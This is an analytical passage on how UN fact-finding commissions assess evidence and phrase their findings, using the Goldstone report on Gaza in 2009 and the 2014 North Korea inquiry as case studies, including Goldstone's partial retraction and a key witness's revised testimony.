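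The main guidance on finding, preserving and verifying online material is the Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations, which the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and OHCHR launched in 2020. Investigators save the file with its web address and the time of capture, and compute a hash, a string of characters that would come out differently if anyone altered the file. A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since they saved it, but it can't show that the file was genuine to begin with. To check that, they examine who posted it, technical data such as the creation date, and the content, for instance whether a chimney and the hills behind it match the site.

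The Protocol predates the spread of convincing AI-generated video. The *Call for Feedback* from UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center notes that many investigators now also use generative AI in their daily work. The Center and InterJust, in cooperation with OHCHR, are asking users where the Protocol falls short and where they most need guidance on AI, and will use the answers in future guidance. As fakes improve, a realistic appearance becomes weaker evidence that a video is authentic, so a known source and independent witnesses matter more.

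UN missions treat a video as first-hand evidence only after authenticating it, but Ali and colleagues found that missions often do not explain how they authenticate videos. For one video, the 2019 inquiry into protests in the Palestinian territory stated that the commission had authenticated it but did not explain how. A member of the commission said in an interview that at least three witness statements supported the videos, and that about 95% of the videos the commission used came from social media.

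A genuine recording can still mislead if it has been edited. The same inquiry reported that Israeli officials relied on edited footage of an interview with a Palestinian medic who had been killed. In the full interview, the medic spoke of acting as a human shield for injured demonstrators, but the edited version gave the impression that the medic wanted to shield Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza.

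OHCHR suggests that investigators watch a video with the witness who supplied it and ask for an explanation. The bricklayer did not film the video from the brickworks, so he should finish his own account before he sees it. Otherwise he may remember what it shows as something he witnessed.

Written documents need similar care, because someone may have planted them. A local person who knows the official paperwork may notice a missing stamp or a signature in the wrong place. Missions count public admissions by a party to the conflict as first-hand evidence, but Ali and colleagues found it unclear whether social media posts from accounts linked to that party qualify.

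Satellite images are especially useful when a government keeps investigators out. The mission on South Sudan used them to estimate that 7,345 structures had been damaged or destroyed in parts of one state. Investigators need to know roughly where and when to look, and can then narrow down the date by comparing images. One pair in OHCHR's manual shows a mosque intact on 8 March 2011 and destroyed on 14 March, so it was destroyed within those six days.

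Missions generally treat satellite images from reliable providers as first-hand evidence, but still look for corroboration because the images rarely show an event as it happens or who was responsible. In the illustration, they show freshly turned earth behind the kilns between 9 and 14 March. This could be a mass grave, but people also dig for clay at a brickworks.

### Rival explanations, review and drafting

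Because no defence lawyer takes part, a commission's own staff have to argue the other side. They can test each explanation by asking what evidence they would expect to find if it were true. Suppose they suspect that soldiers killed prisoners and buried them at a brickworks. If someone had been digging there for clay instead, there should be signs of renewed production, but the kilns show no heat and no new bricks appear in the yard. If insurgents had killed the prisoners, it would be odd for army lorries to arrive that evening and leave an hour later.

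The 2019 inquiry tested Israeli forces' explanation that they had targeted a 16-year-old because of his previous activities. A video showed a man near the boy urging on the crowd, which suggested that the man had been the intended target.

A commission should also invite the government to respond. Some commissions have drawn inferences from a government's silence. Harwood compares this with a European Court of Human Rights rule that a state may have to provide an explanation when it alone knows the relevant facts and there is already a strong presumption of violations. She also cites the legal scholar Frédéric Mégret, who warns against using adverse findings to punish a state for refusing to cooperate.

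The calculation above supports his caution. A government that never cooperates with inquiries would be silent whether or not its soldiers had killed the prisoners, so its silence should not change the odds. Silence is more informative if the government answers some allegations in detail but ignores one that its own records could easily disprove.

Before drafting, an analyst checks the file for gaps and missing consents, and may send investigators back for more information. The commission's members decide its conclusions. Most UN reports have a limit of 10,700 words, so many commissions put the supporting detail in annexes, which are usually not translated. A few have sent their draft to the government for comment before publication.

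The brickworks might end up as three sentences:

> The Commission has reasonable grounds to believe that soldiers of the Fourth Brigade shot at least 14 detainees at the brickworks on or about 11 March. It was unable to verify reports of further deaths. The killings may amount to war crimes.

The commission replaces the charity's figure of about twenty with "at least 14", the number of victims whom first-hand witnesses could account for. It is confident enough to name the brigade, but not to say publicly who gave the order.

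### What the usual phrases mean

Commissions have no shared definitions for the phrases they use in their findings, and each report's explanation of its methods takes priority over any general guide. Commissions usually use the phrases as follows.

| Phrase | Usual meaning | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "Found" or "established" | The evidence meets the report's standard of proof | How far it exceeds the standard |
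| "Reasonable grounds to believe" | The evidence meets this particular standard | Whether the claim is more likely true than not |
| "Credible allegations" | The claims deserve investigation | Whether the event happened |
| "Unable to verify" | The evidence does not meet the standard | Whether the allegation is true or false |
| "May amount to" | The conduct could fit a legal category | Whether every element of the crime is present |

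In a report that uses the reasonable grounds standard throughout, "found" expresses the same minimum level of certainty as "reasonable grounds to believe", although it sounds firmer. Ali and colleagues note that "no doubt" and "unquestionable" signal a high threshold, while "credible evidence" and "reasonable to presume" signal a low one.

AFP's *US suspected of war crimes in Iran, govt repression rising* (2026) reported a UN mission's conclusion that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed war crimes against civilians in Iran. The headline's "suspected" conveys that standard better than "guilty" would.

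When a commission writes that it was "unable to verify" an allegation, it does not clear anyone. The Libya commission found that some NATO air strikes had caused civilian casualties at places that showed no sign of military use, but it felt unable to draw conclusions from the information NATO provided. Later evidence may also supply what was missing, as it did when the Syria commission returned to the 2012 killings at Houla.

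"May amount to" qualifies the legal classification of the facts, not the facts themselves. A commission may be sure that soldiers shot prisoners but unsure whether the fighting was intense enough to count as an armed conflict, without which there can be no war crime. It may also want to leave the classification to a court. The wording "credible allegations of killings that may amount to crimes against humanity" leaves open both the facts and their legal classification.

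### Naming people or keeping their names sealed

Since 2011, about half of the mandates for UN human rights investigations have called for identifying those responsible in some form. The practice goes back at least to 1984, when the UN Commission on Human Rights published a list of more than 300 names in connection with the crime of apartheid in South Africa.

OHCHR's *Who's Responsible?* (2018) gives investigators minimum steps for identifying individuals, and further measures for when they have the means. It treats the decision to identify someone separately from how to use the information. Investigators can map a chain of command and build a dossier on an officer without publishing anything about him. According to the foreword, they must respect the presumption of innocence and the right to a fair trial, as well as victims' right to the truth and to a remedy.

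These rights can conflict. El Salvador's Truth Commission argued that "the whole truth cannot be told without naming names". But under the UN principles on impunity, a commission must corroborate its information and give a person a chance to reply before naming them. It can seldom offer that chance when the suspect is serving in an army that refuses all contact.

Most commissions that identify individuals keep the list sealed, as the Darfur commission did, and publish only the name of the army unit or institution. A careful list records what each person may have done. Harwood notes that when the commission on Eritrea compiled its list, it considered the forms of criminal liability, such as ordering a crime or failing as a commander to prevent it.

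In the illustration, two witnesses heard soldiers address their captain by name, and the deserter's list places him at the brickworks that night. The commission publishes the brigade's name and puts the captain's name on the sealed list. Keeping his name secret protects him if the witnesses are wrong, but it also means the victims' families don't learn it and outsiders can't check the evidence against him.

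If a prosecutor later asks for the file, the commission's members decide whether to share it while the commission exists, and OHCHR handles the request afterwards. If a witness agreed that the International Criminal Court could see his statement, the court's prosecutor may receive it as long as this would not endanger him. A prosecutor from another country would need his fresh consent.

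## Gaza, 2009: the Goldstone report and its author's reconsideration

In April 2011 the South African judge Richard Goldstone took back one of the most serious findings of the UN fact-finding mission he had chaired. The mission had investigated the Gaza war of 2008–09 and concluded that Israel had deliberately attacked civilians. Goldstone wrote that Israel had not targeted civilians as a matter of policy. The mission's three other members stood by their report, and the UN had no procedure for settling the disagreement.

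Israel launched Operation Cast Lead on 27 December 2008 and described it as a response to rocket fire from Gaza. After a week of air strikes it sent in ground troops, and the fighting lasted until 18 January 2009. Israel put the Palestinian death toll at 1,166, and the Hamas-led authorities in Gaza put it at 1,444. Thirteen Israelis died, three of them civilians.

### A mandate widened by letter

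The Human Rights Council called for a mission on 12 January, while the fighting continued. Its resolution concerned violations in the Palestinian territory, particularly those due to Israel's attacks on Gaza. The Jewish Chronicle noted that the original task was to investigate Israel alone.

Goldstone, a former chief prosecutor of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals, obtained a wider mandate. The mission was to investigate "all violations" connected with the operation, "whether before, during or after", which covered the rockets that Palestinian groups had fired at Israeli towns. The Council's president put the new wording in the letter appointing the members. The resolution itself did not change, so critics could still quote its one-sided text.

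The mission used its wider mandate and found that both Israeli and Palestinian forces had committed war crimes. But Israel refused to cooperate because it considered the Council irredeemably biased, a charge it repeated against the Council's later commission on the same conflict.

Critics could also object to the choice of members. Hina Jilani had served on the Darfur commission, and Desmond Travers was a retired Irish colonel. The Jewish Chronicle reported that Christine Chinkin, a law professor in London, had signed a letter to *The Times* stating that Israel had committed war crimes in Gaza. Even if her opinion was correct, having already published it made her a poor choice to investigate the same question.

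### What the mission had to work with

Israel would not let the mission meet officials, see documents, or enter Israel or the West Bank. Goldstone later said he had "pleaded" for cooperation, according to Brandeis University's *Justice Richard Goldstone and former Israeli ambassador Dore Gold discuss*. The members reached Gaza through Egypt and heard Israeli victims by telephone and at public hearings in Geneva. Before finishing, they sent Israel a list of questions, which it did not answer. They had a long paper in which the Israeli government gave its view of the facts and the law, but no orders, radio logs, drone footage or testimony from the officers in command.

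The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the United Nations Fact-Finding Mission on the Gaza Conflict* (2009) is based on about three months of work, in which the mission conducted 188 interviews and reviewed more than 300 documents, 30 videos and 1,200 photographs. The mission investigated 36 incidents in Gaza that it considered illustrative of the main patterns of violations. Eleven of these involved allegations that Israeli forces had directly attacked civilians and killed some of them.

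The mission found people in Gaza reluctant to discuss the armed groups, so its evidence was likely weakest on whether fighters had been near a particular house. Their presence could determine whether an attack on the house was lawful.

The mission asked whether it had "sufficient information of a credible and reliable nature" to make a finding. It did not use the phrase "reasonable grounds to believe" or name any other standard of proof. Its test is circular, because readers cannot tell from it how sure the members had to be before they considered the information sufficient. The members added that their findings did not "pretend to reach the standard of proof applicable in criminal trials".

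In the report's detailed chapter, the mission wrote that the killings it had examined "would constitute" grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, the most serious class of war crime. In the summary, which far more people would read, it dropped the qualification and wrote that the conduct "constitutes" grave breaches.

### The al-Samouni family

One of the deadliest of these 11 incidents took place in Zeytoun, in the south of Gaza City, where the extended al-Samouni family lived among small farms. Israeli soldiers arrived before dawn on 4 January 2009. Relatives told the mission that soldiers forced their way into the house of Ateya al-Samouni, shot him as he held up his identity papers and fatally wounded his four-year-old son Ahmad. At other houses the soldiers knocked, searched the occupants and sent them to the home of another relative, Wa'el al-Samouni. By noon about 100 people were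 inside, most of them women and children.

Early the next morning, five men stepped out to collect firewood. A projectile struck beside them, and within about five minutes two or three more hit the house. A survivor counted 21 dead and 19 injured. The army did not let ambulance crews reach the area until the afternoon of 7 January. When the family returned on 18 January, they found that the army had demolished the house on top of the bodies.

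The mission visited the site, interviewed five members of the family and several neighbours, and heard two survivors testify in public. Ambulance drivers described what they had found, and an 8 January statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross supported their account. The contrary evidence was a statement by an Israeli army spokesman that the army had not gathered people into any building and had not targeted any building in or near Zeytoun that day.

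The evidence that the attack took place was strong. To establish intent, the mission reasoned from the circumstances:

1. Israeli soldiers controlled the neighbourhood, and nobody was fighting there at the time.
2. They had searched the families and sent them to the house, so "the Israeli forces" knew that it held about 100 civilians.
3. The first projectile landed next to the men and the others hit the house after the survivors had run inside, so the weapon was accurate and whoever used it could respond quickly.
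4. The men and then the house were therefore "the intended targets of the attack".

The mission then classified the attack as a direct and intentional strike against civilians. But an army can hit a house on purpose believing that fighters are inside. To rule this out, the mission relied on its second step, which treats the army as one person. The soldiers in the neighbourhood knew who was in the house, but the mission had no direct evidence of whether the officer who ordered the strike also knew.

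More interviews with survivors would have made it more certain that the attack happened, but would hardly have changed the odds that it was deliberate. Survivors would have seen the same projectiles hit the same house whether that officer knew about the civilians or had mistaken them for fighters.

The mission did consider whether an attack was a mistake when Israel claimed it was. Israeli forces had bombed the al-Daya family's house, killing 22 people, and Israel said it had meant to hit a weapons store next door. The mission doubted this, but accepted that if it was true, the killings were not wilful. For the al-Samouni house, Israel had offered only a denial, which the evidence contradicted.

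### What Israeli investigators found

The army began a special investigation of the al-Samouni case ten months after the attack. Press reports indicated that it found nothing unusual in the strike. A criminal investigation followed. Ynet's *Case closed* reports that investigators questioned Colonel Ilan Malka, the brigade commander who had approved the strike, and that the army put his promotion on hold.

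Malka reportedly told investigators that nobody had warned him about civilians in the building. But air force officers had reportedly told him that civilians might be there, and soldiers from his own unit had sent some of those civilians to the building. The strike could have been a terrible error if Malka's account was true, but if the officers were right, he had at least ignored a warning.

Military prosecutors closed the case on 1 May 2012. In a letter quoted by BICOM, a British organisation that provides briefings on Israel, they accepted that the victims "did not take part in the fighting". They concluded that nobody had killed these civilians knowingly and directly, or through haste and negligence that would carry criminal responsibility. In a statement carried by Scoop's *Gaza* (2012), B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights group that had filed a complaint, said the prosecutors considered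 any claim of deliberate harm completely disproved. The Palestinian Centre for Human Rights, which represented the victims, rejected the outcome and asked, "How is this possible?" (PCHR, 2012).

The investigation confirmed the mission's finding that the strike had killed civilians, but contradicted its finding on intent. However, the army was investigating its own officers, and the prosecutors' letter did not give outsiders enough information to weigh Malka's account against the air force's. Deliberate killing now looks less likely than it did in 2009, but the public evidence does not support the claim that it was "completely disproved".

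Military records can also be incomplete. Human Rights Watch (2012) cited an Israeli newspaper report that news of another of the 36 incidents, the fatal shooting of a mother and daughter, had not gone higher than the brigade. Israeli and Palestinian accounts differed even on the date, and prosecutors apparently did not try to interview the Palestinian witnesses again. The prosecutors charged a soldier with the manslaughter of an unknown person, because he had admitted to shooting one man and they could not match this to the deaths of two women.

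### From incidents to a policy

In its report to the UN Human Rights Council, the mission also concluded that the operation as a whole was a "deliberately disproportionate attack designed to punish, humiliate and terrorize a civilian population". It had "no doubt" that responsibility lay first with those who had planned and ordered the operation.

Some of the evidence for a policy was stronger than the rest. The mission had inspected a bombed flour mill, wrecked wells and flattened chicken farms, and had found no military reason for destroying them. Israel acknowledged attacking government buildings, which it considered part of Hamas's "terrorist infrastructure". The mission and Israel therefore agreed that Israel had chosen some civilian sites as targets, but disagreed about whether this was lawful.

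The mission relied partly on Israeli soldiers' published testimony as evidence about the killing of civilians. One soldier recalled a commander's instruction: "If you are not sure – shoot." This supports a finding that commanders accepted a high risk of killing civilians, but not the graver accusation that they wanted civilians dead.

The mission also cited Israel's precise weapons, its careful planning and its claim to have made almost no errors as evidence that the incidents resulted from deliberate decisions. This reasoning is weak, because an army that fires thousands of shells and errs once in a hundred times will still make dozens of errors, and investigators who examine the worst incidents are especially likely to find them.

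### "Nothing proven"

About a week after the full report came out, Goldstone described it much more cautiously than its text would suggest. *Goldstone*, an article in the American Jewish newspaper The Forward, quotes him from an interview on 2 October 2009: "If this was a court of law, there would have been nothing proven." He said his mission had done the best it could with the material it had, and that its conclusions about war crimes were conditional.

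When Goldstone became the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor in 1994, he received the findings of an earlier UN inquiry. He recalled that his office could not use them as evidence, but that they were a useful "road map" that showed investigators where to look. He hoped that Israel would use his own report in the same way, and said he would not be embarrassed if many of its allegations turned out to be wrong.

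This reasonably describes what a fact-finding mission is for, but it does not match how the mission wrote. The report states repeatedly, and without qualification, that Israel violated particular rules. Avi Bell, an Israeli law professor, told The Forward that fact-finding should begin with such accusations, not end with them. Goldstone's remark also understates the strength of some of the evidence. A court could probably have established from the Red Cross statement, the photographs and the survivors' testimony that dozens of civilians were killed or wounded in the al-Samouni house, but establishing intent would have been much harder.

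### The follow-up committee

The UN then set up a committee of two judges to assess whether Israel and the Palestinian side were investigating the allegations properly. Its chair was Mary McGowan Davis, a former New York judge. Israel again refused to cooperate, so the committee relied largely on press reports and other secondary sources.

The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Committee of independent experts*, published in March 2011, found that Israel had devoted "significant resources" to investigating more than 400 allegations and had opened 52 criminal investigations, three of which had led to prosecutions. One soldier received seven and a half months in prison for stealing a credit card. Two others received suspended sentences for making a nine-year-old boy search bags they suspected contained explosives. The third case, over the shooting of someone waving a white flag, was still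 open.

Of the investigations into the mission's own allegations, 19 had ended with no violation found, two had been discontinued and three had led to disciplinary action. Six were still open, and the committee could not determine the status of six more incidents. It did not have enough information to establish the status of the al-Samouni investigation. Hamas had not investigated the rocket attacks.

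The committee found no indication that Israel had investigated the people who planned and ordered the operation. Israel's chief military lawyer had told an Israeli commission that his system was built to examine individual incidents and was "not a mechanism for policy."

### What Goldstone withdrew

Two weeks later, Goldstone (2011) published *Reconsidering the Goldstone Report on Israel and war crimes* in the *Washington Post*. He wrote that the report "would have been a different document" if he had known in 2009 what he knew now. He withdrew the finding that Israel had a policy of intentionally targeting civilians. The Forward's *In Op-Ed, Goldstone Retracts Key Findings on Israel’s Intentions* quotes his central statement that Israel's investigations "indicate that civilians were not intentionally targeted as a matter of policy".

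Goldstone's new evidence consisted of what the Israeli military had published about its investigations and the committee's description of them. His main example was the al-Samouni case, where he wrote that the strike had apparently resulted from a commander's misreading of a drone image. He explained that the mission had inferred intent because it had no evidence pointing to any other reasonable conclusion, and he regretted that Israel had not supplied such evidence at the time.

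Goldstone's reconsideration left much of the report intact. He wrote that Israel's investigations had confirmed some of the incidents involving individual soldiers, and he did not withdraw the findings on the destruction of civilian property or the use of human shields. He also wrote that Hamas's intentional targeting of civilians "goes without saying".

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, nonetheless called on the UN to "cancel" the report, and his foreign ministry announced that Goldstone had refuted it. Human Rights Watch (2011) replied that Goldstone had backed away from one particularly controversial charge but had not vindicated Israel's conduct. The text of Goldstone's article better supports Human Rights Watch's reading.

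It is harder to say whether the new evidence justified even the limited withdrawal. In *Where now for the Goldstone report?* (2011), John Dugard, a South African professor of international law, argued that it did not, and that no new facts could possibly have changed Goldstone's mind. That is too strong, since Malka's explanation was new and directly concerned one of the report's gravest incidents. But in April 2011 the investigation of Malka was still open, and Israel had not examined the policy question at all.

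The new evidence weakened the mission's inference from individual incidents to a policy. It therefore gave Goldstone good reason to write that the mission had not established a policy of targeting civilians, but he needed more evidence to write that there was no such policy. The Darfur commission had made the same mistake in its conclusion on genocide, treating a policy that had not been established as one that did not exist.

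### Nobody left to revise the report

Jilani, Chinkin and Travers replied on 14 April in a joint statement, published in The Guardian as *Goldstone report* (2011). They wrote that "nothing of substance" had appeared that would change the report's findings about any party. They noted that the committee had criticized the slow pace of Israel's investigations and found that nobody had investigated the planners. They also objected to the "extraordinary pressure" put on the mission's members since 2009.

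Their reply is persuasive about policy but less so about the al-Samouni house, which they did not discuss. They also argued that neither party had yet given a convincing basis for contradicting the report. That argument puts the burden of proof on the accused, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the report as a first step towards investigations and possible trials.

The three added that there was "no UN procedure or precedent" for reconsidering such a report. The mission had ceased to exist when it presented its work in September 2009. The report was an official UN document, and neither Goldstone nor his colleagues had the authority to amend it. Any further action was up to the General Assembly and the Human Rights Council. The McGowan Davis committee had looked at the Israeli investigations more closely than any other UN body, but its task was to judge whether they were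 adequate, not whether the mission's findings were still correct.

The International Court of Justice can revise a judgment if a decisive new fact emerges, provided that the party requesting the revision did not already know the fact and was not negligent in failing to discover it. Under such a rule, Israel could not have reopened the al-Samouni finding by producing records that its own army had held all along. The rule stops governments from refusing to cooperate, waiting for the findings and then releasing only the documents that help them. But if an inquiry's purpose is to establish the truth, it would be odd to leave a mistaken finding in place because the government seeking the correction already had the evidence.

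A commission that the Council keeps renewing can correct its own reports. When a mission dissolves after one report, the Council could authorize a follow-up committee to publish corrections after hearing from witnesses as well as the government.

The Goldstone mission could also have worded its finding more carefully. It could have written that Israeli forces struck a house to which their own soldiers had sent about 100 civilians, and that only Israel's records could show whether the officer who ordered the strike knew this. Later evidence would not have required a correction, and Israel would still have had to explain what the officer knew.

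## North Korea, 2014: findings without access to the country

The commission of inquiry on North Korea never entered the country, whereas Goldstone's mission had been able to reach Gaza through Egypt and inspect the sites despite Israel's refusal to cooperate. The commission nonetheless concluded in February 2014 that North Korea had committed crimes against humanity under policies set at the highest level of the state, and that these crimes were continuing.

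The Human Rights Council created the commission in March 2013. It was the first such inquiry that the Council had set up without a vote, according to the commission's *Report of the detailed findings of the commission of inquiry* (2014). Michael Kirby, a retired Australian judge, chaired it, and the other members were Sonja Biserko of Serbia and Marzuki Darusman of Indonesia. Darusman was already the UN's special rapporteur on North Korea, an independent expert who reports to the Council. He had called for an inquiry in a report, and the Council took part of the commission's mandate from it. He knew the subject well, but he had also published his opinion on it, and critics had objected to a member of the Gaza mission for the same reason.

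North Korea announced that it would "totally reject and disregard" the Council's resolution. The commission wrote to North Korea's diplomats in Geneva in June and July 2013, and then to its leader, Kim Jong-un. The commission repeated its offer to visit at two UN meetings that autumn and again in January 2014. The diplomats acknowledged the first two letters and restated the rejection, but nobody answered the later approaches. China would not let the commission visit its border with North Korea, where the commission had hoped to interview people who had fled.

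Before publication, the commission sent North Korea its complete findings and invited corrections. It also wrote to Kim Jong Un that international criminal law can hold leaders responsible for their subordinates' crimes. It received no response.

### Hearings in public

The commission relied mainly on people who had left North Korea. More than 80 witnesses and experts testified at public hearings in Seoul and Tokyo in August 2013 and in London and Washington in October. The commission and its staff also conducted more than 240 confidential interviews and received 80 written submissions. The UN Commission of Inquiry's shorter *Report of the commission of inquiry on human rights* (2014) gives the same figures. The total of 320 interviews that is sometimes cited combines the public testimony with the confidential interviews, so it includes experts and counts at least one witness twice.

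Witnesses at the hearings affirmed that they were telling the truth, and the commission put recordings and transcripts on its website. It invited North Korea to send representatives to the hearings in Seoul, London and Washington, where they could have asked to question the witnesses. None came, but the state news agency accused the witnesses of fabricating their testimony. The commission asked for proof, got none, and put the accusation to the witnesses so that they could reply. This was a partial substitute for cross-examination, since the commissioners could ask about a general charge of lying but did not have the government's records to confront the witnesses with.

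Kirby (2014) listed the "power and vitality" of oral testimony in public hearings among ten lessons from the inquiry. The commission gave particular emphasis to testimony from these hearings because experts and the public could judge the witnesses for themselves. This is an advantage over confidential interviews, but the audience can correct a witness only if someone in it knows that the testimony is wrong.

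To protect families, the commission in principle heard in public only from people who had no close family left in North Korea, and it turned down some volunteers whose relatives might have suffered as a result. It also allowed some people to testify because the media had already covered their stories extensively. The hearings therefore tended to favour witnesses who had told their stories many times, and the commission then gave their evidence particular emphasis.

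### Satellite images and former guards

The commission used commercial satellite images to confirm that four political prison camps exist, which North Korea denies. The largest, Camp 16, covers about 560 square kilometres of mountains. Professional analysts examined the images, and former prisoners and guards pointed out where forced labour, torture and executions took place. The commission asked governments for sharper images than it could buy but did not get them.

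The commission also heard directly from people who had worked inside the institutions it was accusing, whereas the Gaza mission had relied on Israeli soldiers' published testimony. Ahn Myong-chol, a former guard at Camp 22, near the Chinese border, testified that his superiors trained guards to regard the prisoners as enemies who were "supposed to die in the camp from hard labour". Other former officials described written instructions for cutting the rations of disobedient prisoners. Former guards were better placed than survivors to explain whether the prisoners' hunger was deliberate.

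### How the commission reached its findings

For an individual incident, the UN Commission of Inquiry generally required one credible first-hand source and independent corroboration from at least one other source. For a pattern, it required several first-hand sources that fitted the rest of its evidence. Corroboration could be second-hand, including human rights groups' published summaries of testimony, although such a summary is not independent if the group interviewed the same witness.

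The commission explained that its "reasonable grounds" standard was lower than the one needed to sustain an indictment, but high enough to call for further investigation. It applied this standard to every finding in the report, whether or not the words appeared beside it. It then asked whether the facts amounted to crimes against humanity, which require a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. It found three such attacks:

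- The state was attacking people it considered a threat to the political system. They included prisoners, people who tried to flee the country, and Christians.
- During the famine of the 1990s in particular, the leadership knowingly made starvation worse in order to preserve the system.
- The state had abducted people from South Korea, Japan and other countries, or had refused to let them go home, to obtain their labour and skills.

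The commission had different kinds of evidence for these attacks. North Korea had admitted abducting 13 Japanese nationals, which made that part of the third finding unusually secure. The commission was less certain about the total, estimating that "well over 200,000" people from abroad may have become victims of enforced disappearance since 1950. It accepted that factors beyond the government's control had contributed to the famine, so that finding depended on what the leaders knew and what else they could have done.

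The commission relied on testimony to conclude that the crime of extermination had been committed in the camps. Former prisoners of different camps described rations too small to live on. The commission concluded that thousands of prisoners died each year, and that hundreds of thousands had died over five decades. Testimony from guards and officials indicated that the authorities knew prisoners would die. The commission treated the deaths as part of a systematic attack because the state had organised the camps centrally and for a political purpose.

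The commission held that extermination requires only that perpetrators know the conditions they impose will cause mass deaths. It acknowledged in a footnote that some scholars think perpetrators must intend those deaths. This disagreement is about law rather than evidence, so a standard of proof cannot settle it. On other disputed points, the commission used the narrower of the ICC and customary international law definitions so that its findings would satisfy both.

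The commission of inquiry could not directly observe how the leadership made decisions. It inferred central direction from the coordination between the security services, the army, the courts and the ruling party, and called this the "only conclusion" that could explain the coordination. Requiring that only one conclusion fit the evidence is a more demanding test than reasonable grounds. The commission could not determine how power was divided between the party's leading bodies and the National Defence Commission, which directed the security forces.

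### Why it did not find genocide

The UN Commission of Inquiry considered genocide under the heading "A case of political genocide?" but did not find that it had occurred. One of its two reasons was that the Genocide Convention does not protect political or social groups, and North Korea chose most of the camps' victims for their supposed political opinions or social class. The commission was sympathetic to a wider definition but did not think it needed one, because crimes against humanity were grave enough to demand a response.

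The Genocide Convention protects religious groups, so whether the treatment of Christians and other believers in the 1950s and 1960s amounted to genocide depended on the evidence. By North Korea's own figures, the religious share of the population fell from almost 24 per cent in 1950 to 0.016 per cent in 2002. These figures do not show how many believers the state killed and how many fled, gave up their faith or hid it. The commission had also received information about purges of believers. It could not tell whether the authorities had wanted to crush organised religion or to destroy the believers physically, and wrote that the answer would require North Korean archives. Unlike the Darfur commission, it did not conclude from its lack of evidence that there had been no genocidal policy.

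Christian Today's *Parliamentary report warns of crimes against humanity in Kim Jong-un's North Korea* (2021) describes a later inquiry that went further. An informal group of British parliamentarians saw "reasons to believe" that some atrocities against Christians, half-Chinese children and the "hostile" class amounted to genocide. The state assigns people to the "hostile" class for political and social reasons, so a genocide finding for that group faces the same legal obstacle as one for the camps. Enos, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argues that the question of genocide should be reexamined, particularly for Christians.

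The commission also could not establish what had happened to the prisoners of Camp 22, which closed in 2012 after holding an estimated 30,000 to 50,000 people. Some observers thought the prisoners had been moved to other camps. Others saw too little new construction at those camps to house them and had heard that many had starved.

### Who could testify

The potential witnesses were the people who had left North Korea, at most 30,000, and most came from provinces bordering China. The commission acknowledged that it knew more about those provinces than about the rest of the country. Many potential witnesses refused to speak even in confidence because they feared for their families.

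The evidence was also old. Kim Young-soon, a former dancer, described Camp 15 in the 1970s, and Kang Chol-hwan, who entered it at age nine, described the decade after 1977. Others were imprisoned in the early 2000s. The commission wrote that it knew of nobody released from Camp 15 since 2007, yet it quoted a woman held there until 2010 without explaining how she got out. The commission could not confirm many recent allegations because people needed years to reach safety and find the courage to speak.

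The lack of access to the country matters most for the finding that the crimes were continuing. Recent satellite images showed that the camps were still in use, but not how guards treated the prisoners. The commission reasoned that the policies and institutions behind the earlier abuses remained in place. That is enough for reasonable grounds, but a prosecutor charging a camp commander with crimes committed in 2013 would need much more recent testimony.

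The number of prisoners is less certain than the existence of the camps. The commission cited a South Korean research institute's estimate of 80,000 to 120,000 political prisoners, based on satellite images and testimony. Two other organisations gave similar figures, but they had to use the same kinds of evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. One of them, the Database Center for North Korean Human Rights, had also reconstructed why 832 prisoners were in the camps, and found that 35.7 per cent were there only because of a relative's supposed offence. That percentage describes the cases the group could trace and may not hold for all prisoners.

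The commission recognised that most witnesses also disliked the North Korean government. It tried to compensate by reading the government's reports to UN human rights bodies and including relevant figures, even ones it could not confirm.

### Shin Dong-hyuk changes his story

Shin Dong-hyuk, the best-known survivor of the camps, testified on the first day of the commission's hearings in Seoul. His biography, *Escape from Camp 14* by the American journalist Blaine Harden, had been a bestseller. Shin said that he was born in Camp 14, that guards tortured him over a fire when he was 14, and that he had reported his mother and brother for planning to escape and then watched their executions.

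In January 2015 he told Harden that parts of the story were wrong. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Celebrated Korean gulag defector changes story. Does that change the truth?*, he said that he had moved as a child to nearby Camp 18, and that some of the most important events had happened there. He also significantly changed the dates of events such as his torture. Harden still believed that the torture had taken place.

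North Korea had been trying to discredit Shin for months. *North Korean defector changes account of his life story* (2015) connects this campaign to the government's fight against a General Assembly resolution that backed the commission's findings. In October 2014 the government released a video of Shin's father, whom Shin had believed dead. The Guardian's *North Korean defector changes story after seeing father in video* (2015) reported that seeing the video had tormented Shin and may have led him to change his account. One Free Korea, a blog fiercely critical of the government, argued in *Forgive Shin Dong Hyok the man* (2015) that the father's statements, presumably against the video makers' wishes, supported Shin's new account of growing up in a different camp.

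Kirby answered that the partial retraction was not significant for the commission's conclusions and that the report contained just two paragraphs of Shin's testimony. He later called it a "minor element" before an audience in Washington, NK News reported. Darusman also stood by the findings and pointed out that Shin was one of hundreds of people interviewed, according to Vatican Radio (2015).

Kirby's count was too low. The commission used Shin's evidence in at least ten paragraphs of its detailed findings, and he was one of the witnesses who explained the satellite images of the camps. But his main point, that the conclusions did not depend on Shin, can be checked by taking Shin's testimony out:

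| Finding | Other evidence cited | Effect of removing Shin |
|---|---|---|
| The camps exist and are in use | Former guards and prisoners, satellite images | Almost none |
| The authorities deliberately starved prisoners | Former prisoners of Camps 15 and 18, former guards and officials | Small |
| The state imprisoned people for their relatives' offences | Several survivors and former officials | Small |
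| Conditions inside Camp 14 | Satellite images and a published account of another prisoner | Considerable |
| Camps expected children to denounce their parents | None quoted with the finding | Large |

Kirby was therefore right about the main conclusions but not about every detail. Moving events from Camp 14 to Camp 18 also mattered because the camps differed. Camp 14 was still operating in 2014, and the commission believed that all prisoners there were held for life, whereas Camp 18 had closed in 2006 and some of its prisoners had been able to win release.

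The episode also exposed a weakness in how the commission used individual stories. It had written that it accepted the testimony it quoted as truthful, and that a quoted account might be only an illustration of a finding with wider support. For Shin's torture and his mother's execution, it cited only his own testimony at the hearing, so readers could not tell whether anyone had corroborated it. A commission should illustrate its findings with stories it can corroborate, because readers will remember them and an accused government will attack them.

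North Korea could have helped prevent the mistake, because it had the complete findings before publication and probably knew where Shin had lived. But saying that he had named the wrong camp would have contradicted its claim that there were no camps.

### What a refusal can prove

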